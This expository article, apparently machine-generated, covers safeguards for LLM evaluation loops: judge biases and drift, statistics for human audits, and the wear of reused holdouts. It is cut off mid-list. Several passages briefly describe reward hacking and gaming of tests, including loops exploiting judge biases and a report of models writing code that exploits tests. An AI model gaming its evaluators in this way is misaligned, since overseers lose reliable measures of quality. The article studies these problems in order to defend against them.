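# Safeguards for LLM evaluation loops: periodic human review, untouched holdouts and rotating evaluators

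## How an evaluation loop works and how its evaluator fails

In an evaluation loop, a person or program repeatedly changes a software system to try to improve it, an evaluator scores each new version, and the score determines whether the change stays. Teams that build products on large language models (LLMs) depend on these loops because a small edit to a model's instructions can change its behaviour unexpectedly. The evaluator can be a person, a test suite or a simple metric, but it is often a second LLM, called an LLM-as-a-judge, or judge for short.

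LLM judges are popular because they cost much less than human evaluators. *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (Commey, 2026) cites earlier studies that put human evaluation at $1,000 or more per thousand outputs and an LLM judge at $10 to $50, with a correlation of roughly 0.70 to 0.85 between judge and human labels. These ranges are approximate and vary a lot by task.

The drawback of this saving is that the loop treats the judge's errors as correct. The survey *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026) describes this as a ceiling, because a self-improvement loop can be no better than the signal that replaces human judgment. Three safeguards address the problem: regular human review, a benchmark that nobody optimises against, and a changing set of judges. How much each helps depends on how the loop works and how its judge fails.

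### One loop, step by step

In one example, the system is a shop's customer-support assistant, an LLM that answers questions using a collection of help pages. The loop changes only the assistant's prompt, the standing instructions that the model reads before each question.

The team must first define a good answer. Commey gives the example of a support chatbot. "Helpful" might mean that the assistant responds within five seconds, gives the customer a next step and avoids jargon. "Accurate" might mean that the retrieved documents support every factual claim, that dates and numbers match the source, and that the assistant declines when the sources are insufficient. These written criteria form the rubric. A script can check the response time, but checking for jargon requires reading the answer, so the team leaves such criteria to the judge. The judge receives the question, the answer and the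 rubric, and returns "accept" or "reject".

The team also needs a development set, meaning cases whose results the optimiser may see and use. Commey suggests 50 to 200 cases, few enough to run on every change. The optimiser is whoever or whatever proposes the changes, in this example another LLM. With 100 past customer questions, one turn of the loop might go like this:

1. The assistant answers all 100 questions with its current prompt, and the judge accepts 70 answers.
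2. The optimiser reads the 30 failures and drafts a new prompt.
3. The assistant answers the same 100 questions with the new prompt, and the judge accepts 76.
4. The acceptance rule compares 76 with 70 and keeps the new prompt.

Step 3 matters even when a change looks harmless. When Commey appended generic good-practice rules to the user prompt of Qwen 2.5 7B, a small open model, the number of document-based answers that passed the citation and content checks fell from 26 of 30 to 9.

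Published loops use different acceptance rules. Wahi (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle*, describes production loops that keep a rewrite if the pass rate on the optimiser's own cases does not fall. Chen, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *When the Critic Falls Behind*, require a change to raise the score by more than 0.05 on validation tasks separate from those whose failures prompted it, and reserve another set of tasks for the final report. *Regimes* (2026) applies two gates in sequence, one on the cases the optimiser worked from and one on held-out cases. The margin matters when the set is small, because a rule that accepts ties will also accept a rewrite that had no effect, or a slightly worse one that scored well by chance.

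In *Autorubric* (2026), a judge graded an agent's work against a rubric, and a revising LLM received the failed criteria as feedback. A single revision raised the score from 0.47 to 0.85, but the rubric score alone cannot show whether the work itself improved as much.

### The loop that tunes the judge

A team can improve the judge's prompt in much the same way. People label a set of answers, the judge scores the same answers, and an optimiser rewrites the judge's prompt until the scores match the labels more often. Wahi runs this as a separate loop and tracks exact matches and average error against reference scores. *PromptOps* (Kleinkop, Janusko and colleagues, 2026) breaks the job into four decisions: when to retune, which method to use, which past feedback to use and how to rewrite the prompt. *Who Grades the Grader?* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) trains the metric on ten reference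 items and then audits it on held-out items that the optimiser never reads.

It is easy to confuse the two loops, since both end with a number going up. In the assistant's loop the number measures how well the assistant satisfies the judge. In the judge's loop it measures how well the judge matches the labels, so that loop needs an outside reference, while the assistant's can run for months without one. (Terminology is little help here: *Closed-Loop Agent Evaluation* (2026) calls the correction of the evaluation the inner loop and the regression testing of the agent the outer one.)

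*Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026), a framework paper, distinguishes adaptation to a fixed evaluator from co-adaptation, where the team repairs the judge, the optimiser responds to the repair, and the team has to repair the judge again. A defence that controls one process may have no effect on the other.

### The proxy gap

The framework paper, from September 2026, also gives a usable definition of the underlying problem. Write J for the expected true quality of the assistant's answers, over the questions customers ask, and Ĵ for the expected score from the judge. The proxy gap is

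g = Ĵ − J

with both quantities on the same scale. True quality is an idealisation. In practice a team estimates it from expert labels or independent tests, which have faults of their own. The gap also belongs to a particular version of the assistant: a new prompt produces different answers, and the judge may be wrong about those by a different amount.

The judge's errors harm the loop when they differ between candidates. If the judge gave every answer ten points too many, the ranking of rewrites would stay the same, and the loop would keep the same ones a perfect judge would keep. A constant error would still distort decisions based on a fixed pass mark, such as "release above 80".

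The judge overrates some rewrites and underrates others, and those errors don't cancel over many rounds because the loop keeps the high scorers. Suppose the optimiser drafts ten prompts of equal quality, and the judge's scores scatter around the truth in a bell curve with a standard deviation of 3 points. The highest of the ten scores will be, on average, about 1.5 standard deviations above the mean, so the winner will look four or five points better than a typical rival even though it is no better. If the scatter is random, scoring the prompts again will expose the mistake. But if the winner scored well because its answers are wordier and the judge overrates wordy answers, the same judge will repeat the mistake, and the next round will start from the wordier prompt.

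This is a case of Goodhart's law, in which a measure becomes unreliable once people make it a target. Wahi's narrower version for loops is that, under enough optimisation pressure, a system tends to satisfy a learnable signal instead of the true objective whenever the signal is easier to satisfy.

The framework paper works through a toy case with five possible outputs. The judge scores three of them about right and badly overrates the other two, which are rare. The worst error is on an output of true quality 0.10 that gets a perfect 1.00, though the starting system produces it only once in 200 tries. Selection means drawing n candidates and keeping the one with the highest score. Wahi's published values give these averages:

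| Candidates per pick | Judge's score | True quality |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.31 |
| 10 | 0.81 | 0.67 |
| 100 | 0.95 | 0.29 |
| 1,000 | 1.00 | 0.10 |

Choosing among ten candidates more than doubles the true quality, but with a hundred candidates it falls below where it started, even as the evaluator's score keeps rising. When the output the evaluator overrates is also the system's most common one, selection lowers true quality from the start.

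Selection is only one way to push on a score. Training changes the model's weights, and the support assistant's loop changes text. Wahi argues against any fixed ranking of these methods by power, including the intuitive one in which training is the most dangerous and prompt editing the mildest. The danger depends on whether the judge's errors lie among the changes a method can reach. Distance from the starting behaviour only limits how much the proxy gap can change. If the judge's error on any single output lies within a range of width M, then moving the system's behaviour by a distance d changes the gap by at most M√(d/2), where d is the KL divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another. In Wahi's counterexample, one set of options moves a long way (0.280) but away from the overrated output, and its gap never exceeds the initial 0.33. Another set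 barely moves (0.013), but it moves towards the overrated output, and its gap reaches 0.40.

This is a problem for prompt loops because capping the number of edits per round does not limit d. A short edit is easy to read and roll back, but one added line can change how the assistant answers every customer. In the toy model, a deliberately restricted stand-in for prompt editing ended with a judge's score of 0.87 and a true quality of 0.04 when the overrated output was the common one. Wahi ran no new experiments on language models, so these results show that such failures can happen, but not how often.

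### Four ways the evaluator fails

Bias is a stable preference for something other than quality. Kleinkop and colleagues list several biases from earlier work: judges respond to the order in which two answers appear, reward length or fluency, and favour outputs from their own model family. Choosing a more capable judge does not by itself remove these biases. Unlike the harmless constant error described above, a length bias changes the ranking because it adds points only to long answers.

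A judge can also be inconsistent. Wang, Song and colleagues (2025) found in *TrustJudge* that one judge's scores conflicted with its own head-to-head verdicts on 23% of pairs, which they attribute mainly to the coarseness of the five-point scale. This inconsistency makes a ranking less precise but doesn't necessarily bias it.

When the loop runs on a biased judge, the system gradually comes to exploit the bias. If the judge overrates apologies, for example, the assistant's prompt fills with instructions to apologise. This can happen without anyone intending it or knowing about the bias, because the loop keeps the versions that score highest. Researchers call this reward hacking. In one of Wahi's production loops, a rewrite packed explanations with words the judge scored highly, without improving accuracy.

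Judge drift is a loss of agreement over time between the judge and the intended human standard. The literature uses the phrase in two senses. In Kleinkop and colleagues' sense, the judge stays fixed but the cases change. For example, customers start asking about a new product, and verdicts that used to match human ones stop matching. In Li's sense (*Who Drifted*, 2026), the judge itself changes because a provider silently updates the model behind the interface. To detect this, Li has the current judge keep re-scoring a frozen set of human-labelled answers. Since neither the answers nor the labels change, only a change in the judge can systematically change the result. A frozen set cannot detect drift in Kleinkop's sense because it contains no questions about the new product.

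Calcification is an informal term for an evaluator whose criteria stay fixed while the system, its users or the intended standard change. The closest published term is probably criteria drift, from *Who Validates the Validators?* by Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024). They watched nine practitioners grade LLM outputs and saw them revise their criteria as they graded, sometimes going back to change earlier grades. The study is small, but *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs* (2024) reports the same behavior among domain experts and lay users. If people discover their standard by looking at outputs, a rubric records only what they had noticed when they wrote it. *GrowLoop* (2026) adds that in a live product the meaning of "good" shifts with users, scenarios and policy. Chen and colleagues describe the version closest to the support assistant's, in which subtler failures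 replace the common ones as the loop fixes them, and a static rubric covers these new failures less and less well.

Calcification and judge drift overlap, since a change of policy can cause both, but they are worth distinguishing because a calcified judge can go on agreeing with human labels. In *The Lifecycle of LLM-as-a-Judge for Large-Scale Recommendation Explanations* (2026), weekly human review repeatedly found gaps in the rubric that need not change the agreement score. Simply letting a model keep the rubric current isn't safe either. The results in *Rubrics Carry the Standard* (2026) imply that when models revise the rubric for outputs of their own family, the family's standard for a good answer can enter the rubric, replacing calcification with bias.

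### Counting the judge's mistakes

To measure a judge, a team compares its verdicts with human labels on the same outputs. Suppose people label 200 of the assistant's answers and the judge scores them too:

| | Judge accepts | Judge rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humans say good | 152 | 8 | 160 |
| Humans say bad | 16 | 24 | 40 |
| Total | 168 | 32 | 200 |

The true-positive rate is the share of good answers that the judge accepts, here 152 of 160, or 95%. The false-positive rate is the share of bad answers that it accepts, here 16 of 40, or 40%. In both rates, "positive" means accepted. *When Evaluators Cry Wolf* (2026), on production judges in an educational product, instead uses "false positive" to mean a good output that the judge flags as bad. Readers therefore need to know which class counts as positive to interpret a quoted rate.

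Judge and humans agree on 176 of the 200 answers, or 88%. That sounds reassuring, but a judge that accepted everything would reach 80%. Cohen's kappa corrects for this. It takes the agreement that two raters would reach by chance, given how often each says "good", and reports how much of the remaining distance they cover:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Humans say "good" 80% of the time and the judge accepts 84%, so chance agreement is 0.80 × 0.84 + 0.20 × 0.16 = 0.704. Kappa is then (0.88 − 0.704) / 0.296, or about 0.59, compared with zero for the judge that accepts everything.

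A high kappa can be misleading for two reasons. First, judges may agree with each other without agreeing more with experts. In *Agreement Without Alignment*, Han and Kim (2026) rewrote the most contested clauses of a rubric and raised a similar measure, Krippendorff's alpha, by 0.069 among a panel of judges on a summarisation benchmark, but detected no change in agreement with expert ratings. Second, these figures describe the judge on ordinary answers, and optimisation in a loop leads to unusual ones. Wahi points out that a class of mistakes can be too rare to noticeably lower the agreement score and still dominate the system's behaviour after optimisation, as the once-in-200 output did in the toy model. For an evaluation loop, the judge's false-positive rate on the answers that a new prompt produces is therefore more useful than its kappa on last month's answers.

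### What each safeguard targets

In human review, people label a fresh sample of outputs at set intervals without seeing the judge's verdicts, and the team compares their labels with those verdicts. This is meant to catch judge drift and calcification, where a judge that was once adequate no longer fits the cases or the standard.

A holdout is a set of cases that the optimiser never sees and the team never uses to choose between changes. It is meant to detect exploitation of the evaluator. However, if the same biased judge scores these cases, they will expose only memorised answers and miss a shortcut that fools the judge on every case. The holdout therefore also needs anchors, which are references independent of the judge, such as known answers or expert labels.

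A team can rotate evaluators by changing which judge scores the outputs, on a schedule or at random, or by having a panel of judges score each one. This targets biases peculiar to a single judge and the exploitation of those biases, but it doesn't correct a bias that every judge shares, such as a preference for long answers.

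## The statistics of human review: how many labels, and how often

A team can use a human audit sample to correct the assistant's score for the judge's mistakes, or to repair the judge itself. Both uses require people to label answers first, and the cost depends mostly on how many bad answers they must read, because the team can measure the judge's false-positive rate (FPR) only on bad answers.

### Drawing and labelling the sample

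For the support assistant, one audit runs as follows:

1. The team draws a random sample of the answers that the current version gave to customers.
2. It hides the judge's verdicts, so that the labellers cannot defer to them.
3. Two people label each answer good or bad against the rubric, without conferring.
4. A third person settles disagreements, under a rule that the team wrote beforehand.
5. The team compares the final labels with the judge's verdicts and computes the true-positive rate (TPR) and the FPR.
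6. It then corrects the score, or it rewrites the judge's prompt and measures the new judge on labels that played no part in the rewriting.

A second labeller doubles the reading, but a single labeller's mistakes can badly distort the FPR. Suppose 23% of answers are bad, and the judge accepts 30% of those and 95% of the good ones. If one labeller marks 3% of the good answers as bad, the judge will have accepted most of them, so they will look like false positives. The measured FPR then rises from 30% to about 36%. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025) assume in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* that labellers agree or that a predefined protocol resolves their disagreements, but a protocol can't remove a mistake that both labellers make.

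Step 6 calls for separate labels because a judge's error rates depend on its prompt and subject matter. *Auditing and Repairing LLM-as-Judge Failures in a Production Text-to-SQL Pipeline* (2026) reports that, in a system that turns questions into database queries, GPT-4o-mini had a kappa of 0.04 against human labels with the prompt then in production and 0.37 with a different prompt. The old error rates therefore no longer apply after any rewrite of the judge's prompt.

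### Why part of the sample must stay random

Random sampling uses many labels on easy answers. A team can instead have people label the answers the judge is least certain about, as long as it also labels a random sample of the rest and weights the labels to correct for the uneven sampling.

Suppose the judge has low confidence in 200 of 1,000 answers and high confidence in the other 800. People label half of the low-confidence group and find 40 bad answers, of which the judge had accepted 20. They label a random tenth of the high-confidence group and find 15 bad answers, of which the judge had accepted 3. Pooling these labels gives an FPR of 23/55, or 42%. But each label in the low-confidence group represents two answers and each label in the high-confidence group represents ten, so the right estimate is (20 × 2 + 3 × 10) / (40 × 2 + 15 × 10), or 30%. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge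 Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) also weights each label in inverse proportion to its chance of selection, in its formula for judges whose errors vary from case to case.

The weights work only if every answer had some chance of selection. If people had labelled only the unsure group, the team would have had no information about bad answers that the judge accepts with confidence, and weighting could not have supplied it. Those answers are the main worry in a loop, because the optimiser moves towards whatever the judge reliably accepts. Most of the noise also comes from the random part. If people had found five confident false positives instead of three, the estimate would have been 39%.

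### Correcting the score

Write θ for the true pass rate, the share of answers that people would call good. The judge accepts good answers at the TPR and bad answers at the FPR, so its observed pass rate is, on average,

observed rate = θ × TPR + (1 − θ) × FPR

Solving for θ gives the correction:

θ = (observed rate − FPR) / (TPR − FPR)

Lee and colleagues take this formula from Rogan and Gladen, who published it in 1978 to estimate how common a condition is from an imperfect screening test. The denominator, TPR − FPR, is Youden's J. It equals 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that accepts good and bad answers equally often, in which case the formula is undefined.

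With a TPR of 0.95 and an FPR of 0.30, an observed pass rate of 80% corrects to 0.50/0.65, or about 77%. Out of every 100 answers, the judge wrongly accepts about seven and wrongly rejects about four, which accounts for the three-point difference. The two kinds of mistake cancel when the true pass rate is about 86%, so the raw score is too high below that rate and too low above it.

The correction works well when its inputs are right. Lee and colleagues simulated a judge with a TPR of 0.9 and an FPR of 0.3, using 1,000 judged answers and 200 human labels, and ran the simulation 10,000 times at each of 21 true pass rates. At all but a few of these rates, the usual 95% confidence interval around the raw score almost never contained the true pass rate. Their corrected interval, which also accounts for uncertainty in the TPR and FPR, contained it about 95% of the time at every rate.

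### The price of an error rate

To estimate an FPR to within a margin d, with 95% confidence, the standard formula for a proportion gives the number of bad outputs that people must label:

n = 1.96² × FPR × (1 − FPR) / d²

Estimating an FPR of 30% to within 5 points takes about 323 bad outputs. If 23% of outputs are bad, a random sample needs about 1,400 outputs to include that many. Having two people label each one takes about 2,800 labels, plus any needed to settle disagreements. An audit of 200 answers with 40 bad ones can estimate an FPR of 40% only to within about 15 points, which is too imprecise to distinguish a judge with an FPR of 30% from one with an FPR of 50%.

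A team that can find bad outputs without reading good ones, for example from customer complaints, can use fewer labels, provided that the bad outputs it finds are typical. Lee and colleagues suggest first labeling about ten good and ten bad outputs, then dividing the remaining labels between the two kinds according to which of the judge's error rates is larger. For the support assistant, their rule gives roughly 61 bad answers for every 100 good ones, compared with 30 in a random sample.

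Lee and colleagues ask why anyone with so many human labels should use the judge at all. With 1,400 random labels, the human pass rate alone has a margin of error of about 2.2 points. Using the same labels to estimate the judge's error rates, then correcting an unlimited number of its verdicts, gives a slightly wider margin of about 2.4 points. The correction narrows the margin only when the judge is accurate enough. On Chatbot Arena, where users vote between two anonymous models' answers, none of the seven judges tested was accurate enough, although GPT-4.1-mini was on AlpacaEval, another benchmark.

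So for a judge like this one, the correction mainly saves labour when the team applies last month's error rates to a version that nobody has labelled, which is also when the correction is least safe.

### Why one calibration expires

Suppose the optimiser finds a style of wrong answer that the judge tends to accept, and the FPR rises from 0.30 to 0.50 while the true pass rate stays at 76.9%. The observed rate becomes 0.769 × 0.95 + 0.231 × 0.50, or 84.6%. The old correction then gives (0.846 − 0.30) / 0.65, or 84%. The corrected score has risen by seven points, more than the raw score did, although the assistant has not improved.

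The old correction makes the false gain larger because it subtracts a constant and then divides by J. With J at 0.65, it stretches every difference between two versions by a factor of 1.54, whether the difference is real or not. When only the FPR has changed, the resulting error is

(1 − θ) × (rise in FPR) / J

If the team applies one pair of error rates to every candidate, the correction cannot change their order, so a loop that keeps the highest scorer will keep the same rewrites. A fixed acceptance margin makes the problem worse, because the correction can lift a gain above the margin. With a 5-point margin, the raw gain of 4.6 points would fail, but the "corrected" gain of 7.1 would pass.

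*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) found larger errors in real data. It compared two small models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, on questions from the MMLU-Pro benchmark. In biology, Gemma was actually 4.8 points ahead, but the two judges' raw scores put it 12.7 and 11.5 points behind. Correcting those scores with error rates shared between the models widened the gaps to 33.0 and 21.8 points, with confidence intervals that excluded zero. Both judges were much worse at grading Gemma's answers. For one of them, J was 0.09 on Gemma's answers and 0.38 on Qwen's.

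Fiedler recommends estimating J separately for each model and reporting the difference before relying on a shared correction. A large difference is a reason to distrust the comparison, but the comparison can still be wrong when the difference is small. In mathematics, where the two models were nearly level, the difference in J was compatible with zero for both judges, yet the shared correction still put Gemma clearly behind. These results compare different models, and two prompts for the same model may well produce more similar errors. Even so, an optimiser that learns from the judge's verdicts can be rewarded for finding the places where those errors differ.

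Estimating the judge's error rates separately for each kind of output is a partial remedy. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) includes the judge's true and false positive rates in its estimate and offers a stratified version, which would suit a judge that is reliable on delivery times but poor on refunds. The stratified version would not help if a new kind of bad answer appeared in an existing category after labelling ended.

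### Prediction-powered inference

Prediction-powered inference (PPI) combines many judge verdicts with few human labels in a different way. It estimates the judge's average error directly, without separating false positives from false negatives. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, developed it for scientists who have a few careful measurements and a great many machine predictions. For a pass rate, the estimate is

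judge's pass rate on the unlabelled answers − (judge's pass rate − human pass rate, on the labelled answers)

If the judge accepts 80% of 10,000 answers, and on 300 further answers it accepts 81% where people accept 78%, then the judge is running three points high and the estimate is 77%. The 95% interval is the estimate plus or minus

1.96 × √(V₁/n + V₂/N)

where n is the number of labelled answers and N the number of unlabelled ones, V₁ is the variance of the difference between verdict and label, and V₂ is the variance of the verdicts. Since N is large, almost all the uncertainty comes from the first term. That term is small when the judge usually matches people, because the differences are then mostly zero.

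A poor judge can make V₁ so large that the interval is wider than the one from human labels alone. *PPI++* (2023) fixes this by giving the judge's verdicts a weight chosen from the data. A weight of zero ignores the judge, and a weight of one gives ordinary PPI. With the support assistant's 1,400 labels and unlimited verdicts, the margin falls from 2.2 points for labels alone to about 1.7 with PPI and 1.6 with PPI++. A team that accepts a margin of 5 points on the pass rate would need about 273 random labels without the judge and about 145 with PPI++. The FPR is harder to estimate than the pass rate, which is why it required 1,400 labels.

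PPI makes no assumption about the judge's accuracy, but it does assume that the labelled and unlabelled answers come from the same distribution and that the judge is independent of the data. The second condition is easy to break in an evaluation loop. If the team tunes the judge's prompt on 300 labels and then uses the same labels to measure the judge's average error, the error will look too small.

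The recommendations in Lee et al. and in Chen, Lu et al. differ because of where the labels come from. The table shows each method's average result, as a percentage, when its labels come only from the original version of the assistant.

| Current version | True pass rate | Raw score | Old error-rate correction | PPI with old labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The version that people labelled | 76.9 | 80.0 | 76.9 | 76.9 |
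| Better answers, same judge error rates | 90.0 | 88.5 | 90.0 | 85.4 |
| Same quality, FPR up to 0.50 | 76.9 | 84.6 | 84.0 | 81.5 |

The second row is the case Lee and colleagues have in mind. The pass rate has changed but the judge's error rates on good and bad answers have not, so the error-rate correction stays accurate while PPI does not. In the third row both are wrong, and the error-rate correction is further off. A loop can produce either case or a mixture, and the raw score alone isn't enough to tell which.

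With fresh labels from the current version, both methods are right or very nearly right on average in every row, so the choice between them depends on precision. Chen, Lu and colleagues prove that, in large samples, PPI is more precise than the error-rate correction unless the judge is perfect, in which case the two are equally precise. They also prove that, under their assumptions, no method can be more precise for yes-or-no verdicts in large samples than PPI++ with the best weight. One assumption is that the choice of which answers to label does not depend on the labels or the verdicts.

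They also tested the methods on Chatbot Arena votes for three pairs of models, using a random 10% of the votes as labels and repeating the split 1,000 times. In several comparisons, the raw score's 90% interval never contained the true win rate. PPI++ had close to the intended coverage with intervals 0.27 to 0.30 wide, while the error-rate correction produced intervals 0.76 to 0.96 wide, which are nearly useless for a quantity between 0 and 1. But the 10% sample had only 40 to 50 labels, and the textbook interval from that many labels without any judge is about 0.23 to 0.26 wide, slightly narrower than PPI++'s. The judges were weak and seem to have saved few labels, if any.

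### When the judge is no better than the model

Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, worked out how much labelling a judge can save at best. Their measure is the factor by which judge verdicts multiply the effective number of human labels. With unlimited verdicts, the largest possible factor is

1 / (1 − ρ²)

where ρ is the correlation, across answers, between the judge's verdict and the human label. For the support assistant ρ² is about 0.47, so the factor is 1.88, which is how 145 labels can do the work of 273. More verdicts can't raise it further.

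Their main result covers a judge whose rate of agreement with the truth is at least one half but no higher than the pass rate of the model it grades. In that case ρ² is at most 0.5, so the factor is at most 2. Roughly, this is because such a judge makes at least as many mistakes as there are bad answers to find, and those mistakes obscure much of the signal.

The proof assumes yes-or-no scores, labels drawn uniformly at random, and an unbiased estimate. It also assumes that the method treats the judge as a black box and does not model which questions the judge gets wrong. In experiments on MMLU, a multiple-choice test, the factor passed 2 only when leading models of the time judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B. On MT-Bench, which compares chatbot answers, the factor came close to 2 in some cases with GPT-4 as the judge but never passed it. Letting the judge report a probability instead of a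 verdict helped a little.

The support assistant does not initially meet the theorem's condition, because its judge agrees with people on 89% of answers and only 77% of the assistant's answers are good. If the assistant improved to 95% and the judge's error rates stayed the same, the judge would agree with people on 94%. The limit would then apply, and the factor would be about 1.4. The factor would also fall to about 1.4 if optimisation raised the judge's FPR to 0.50 without improving the assistant. In both cases, the judge saves less labour as the loop goes on.

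This limit matters less when judging is easier than answering. Dorner and colleagues point out that an evaluator can beat the factor of 2 if it is specialised or if the answers are easy to check. Checking a date or a price may be easy enough for a judge that has the relevant help page, but deciding whether an answer will be useful to an angry customer probably isn't.

According to the same work, a judge that agrees with people on a share r of answers can, without further assumptions, overstate or understate the pass rate by as much as 1 − r. If the judge has 88% agreement on each of two versions, it is certain to rank them correctly only if their true pass rates differ by more than 24 points. That is the worst case, but few prompt edits change the pass rate by nearly that much.

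### How often to label again

A calibration expires because the outputs have changed, so it is better to schedule reviews by the number of accepted changes than by weeks, which appear in none of these formulas. A product with changing customers needs both. *Causal Judge Evaluation* (Landesberg and Narayan, 2025) gives a procedure for deciding when to recalibrate. The team calibrates the judge once, then takes a small labelled sample from each new system, time period or group of users and tests whether the calibrated scores are right on average there. If they are, it keeps the calibration. Otherwise it recalibrates or declines to report an absolute score.

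In a benchmark of 4,961 Chatbot Arena prompts, a calibration made on one system held for a near-copy, a stronger model and a version with a different prompt. It failed for a deliberately unhelpful system, and the test detected the failure. The result for the different prompt is encouraging for prompt loops, but the reference labels came from GPT-5 instead of people. The benchmark also compared five fixed systems, none of which had gone through repeated selection by the judge.

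The smaller the change a team wants to detect, the more labels the follow-up audit needs. After a first audit with 323 bad answers, the team needs about 56 bad answers from the new version, or about 240 random labels, for an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the FPR from 0.30 to 0.50 at the usual 5% significance level. Detecting a rise to 0.40 takes nearly 1,700 labels. A small follow-up audit that detects no rise is therefore weak evidence that the FPR has not changed.

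For most releases, it takes fewer labels to skip the FPR and estimate the new version's pass rate from a fresh sample. The 273 random labels, or 145 to 200 with PPI++ depending on how far the optimiser has exploited the judge, give a margin of 5 points without assuming that any old error rate still holds. The team can keep the full 1,400-label audit for when it needs to know how the judge fails, either on a schedule or after a warning sign. Neither sample can show whether a rewrite that gained two points is a real improvement.

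### Does a fixed human reference lose its meaning?

Dietz, in *LLM-Judge-as-a-System*, argues more generally against calibrating once. She writes about information retrieval, where researchers validate a judge by showing that it ranks existing search systems as people do. Developers then build similar judges into their own systems to reorder results or filter training data. These systems often do improve by human standards, which encourages others to follow. But they also come to produce what the judge rates highly, and the original validation covered no systems of that kind. In her account, this spirals until scores stop tracking quality and people adopt worse systems because of those scores. She compares this to letting a search engine's own top 20 results define which documents are relevant, which would give the engine a perfect but uninformative score.

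Dietz sets four conditions for trusting a judge. The judge should be independent of the system it scores. It should answer narrow questions from a rubric that people can inspect. The evaluation should rest on human-made material that an LLM could not have guessed, such as a list of facts that a good answer must contain. And people should supply fresh judgments on current systems in every evaluation cycle. An evaluator's designers control the last three conditions, but the judge's independence depends on what system developers do. She also argues that the usual technical defences, including groups of judges and varied prompts, eventually fail because developers can build those into their systems too.

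The worked example supports the main part of this claim. Suppose the 1,400 labelled answers from the first audit are the fixed reference. If the judge scores them again after the optimiser has found its new style of wrong answer, its TPR will still be 0.95 and its FPR 0.30, because neither the answers nor the judge has changed. The check will pass every month while the corrected score is seven points too high. Labelling more of the old answers would make the correction more precise but would not remove this error.

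"Loses its meaning" is too strong, however, because the frozen answers can still catch a silent change in the judge, which is Li's purpose for them. Adaptation also doesn't always spoil a calibration. In the second row of the table, the assistant improves greatly and the old error rates remain correct. But without new labels, the team can't tell that case from the one in the third row. Labelled answers go stale fastest, while a list of facts that any good answer to a question must contain lasts longer because it also applies to answers written later.

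Developers can embed human judgment in a system through the labels reviewers produce. Once a team uses its audit labels to rewrite the judge's prompt, the optimiser works against a judge shaped by those labels, so they can no longer serve as an independent check on it. The weakest step in Dietz's paper, a short position paper with no new experiment, is therefore probably its claim that human judgment is structurally different because developers cannot embed it in a system as they can a judge.

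## The statistics of holdouts: why a test set wears out when it is used

A fresh human audit shows how good one version of the assistant is, but it costs too much to repeat for every small rewrite. A holdout is cheaper because the team can run every version on the same cases. However, its score is an unbiased estimate only if no earlier result on those cases has influenced the version being tested.

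### The best of fifty equal prompts

Suppose the holdout has 400 randomly chosen customer questions, each answer passes or fails, and every verdict is correct. Someone who has never seen these questions writes a prompt with a true pass rate of 80%. The standard error of its score is

√(0.80 × 0.20 / 400) = 0.02

or 2 points. The score will usually fall within 4 points of 80%, with errors in either direction about equally likely.

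Now the team scores 50 prompts, all with a true pass rate of 80%, and keeps the best. If the scores are independent, the highest will be about 2.25 standard errors above the mean, on average. The winner will therefore score about 84.5%, which is 4.5 points above its true rate. As with the noisy judge's ten prompts, the bias comes from choosing the highest score, but here the scores vary by chance because of the questions rather than the judge's verdicts. Hardt (2015), in *The reusable holdout*, illustrates the problem with a cartoon about jelly beans, in which one colour eventually correlates with acne if enough colours are tested.

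If the team runs the winner on 400 new questions, its expected score is 80% again, because the new questions played no part in the choice. A fresh holdout removes the false gain but keeps any real one. If the prompts' true pass rates had varied around 80% with a standard deviation of 2 points, the winner would have averaged about 86.4% on the old questions and 83.2% on the new ones.

Prompts in a loop often descend from one another and fail on many of the same questions, which makes the false gain smaller. With a correlation of 0.5 between the prompts' results, it falls from 4.5 to about 3.2 points. Very small sets make the false gain larger. On 24 cases the standard error is about 8 points. In *More Debate, Same Evidence* (2026), two prompts that tied on 24 development cases differed by 8.34 points on 120 held-out cases. *Reflective Prompt Optimization of a Deep-Research Agent* (2026) chose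 a prompt on 24 validation tasks and ran it on 500 tasks about other topics. On those 500, the mean score rose from 0.702 to 0.781, a smaller gain than on the 24. The paper attributes the difference to selection on a small sample with a noisy judge.

### When each attempt learns from the last

In the example, all 50 prompts could have been written before anyone saw a score. In a loop, each new prompt is based on earlier scores, and the false gain can grow much faster, a problem called adaptive overfitting.

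*The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) uses an attack on a machine-learning competition to show how a test set wears out. The host scores each submission against a secret list of yes-or-no answers. A contestant submits lists of random guesses, keeps those that score above 50%, and takes their majority vote on every question. The vote combines the small advantage that each of these lists has on the secret answers. With 400 secret answers and 400 random submissions, the best single submission would score about 57%, but the majority vote would score about 71%. On new questions, both would score 50%.

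For k submissions and n cases, the false gain from this attack grows like √(k/n), while the false gain from picking the best of k fixed submissions grows only like √(log k / n). A prompt optimiser that merges edits from every prompt that scored well on the holdout does something similar to the attack, though less efficiently.

Reusing a holdout can inflate scores even when nobody intends to cheat. *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) simulates an analyst with 10,000 training cases, 10,000 holdout cases and 10,000 variables that have no real connection to the label. The analyst kept variables that correlated with the label in the same direction on both sets, then combined 500 of them into a classifier. It scored over 63% on the holdout, although its true accuracy was 50%, because the analyst used the same holdout to select the variables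 and to score the classifier. *Gaming Without an Attacker* (2026) describes an LLM search loop as the same kind of analyst, and reports that leading models write code that exploits the test without being prompted to cheat.

### Thresholdout

Dwork and colleagues' remedy, the reusable holdout, reveals information about the holdout only when the development score is misleading. Their main algorithm, Thresholdout, adds random noise to its comparisons. This technique comes from differential privacy, a method for releasing statistics that depend very little on any single record. If the answers depend that little on each test case, an optimiser can't learn enough about particular cases to exploit them.

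The team sets a threshold, a noise level and a budget. For each prompt, the algorithm then works as follows:

1. It computes the pass rate on the development set and on the holdout.
2. It adds random noise to the threshold.
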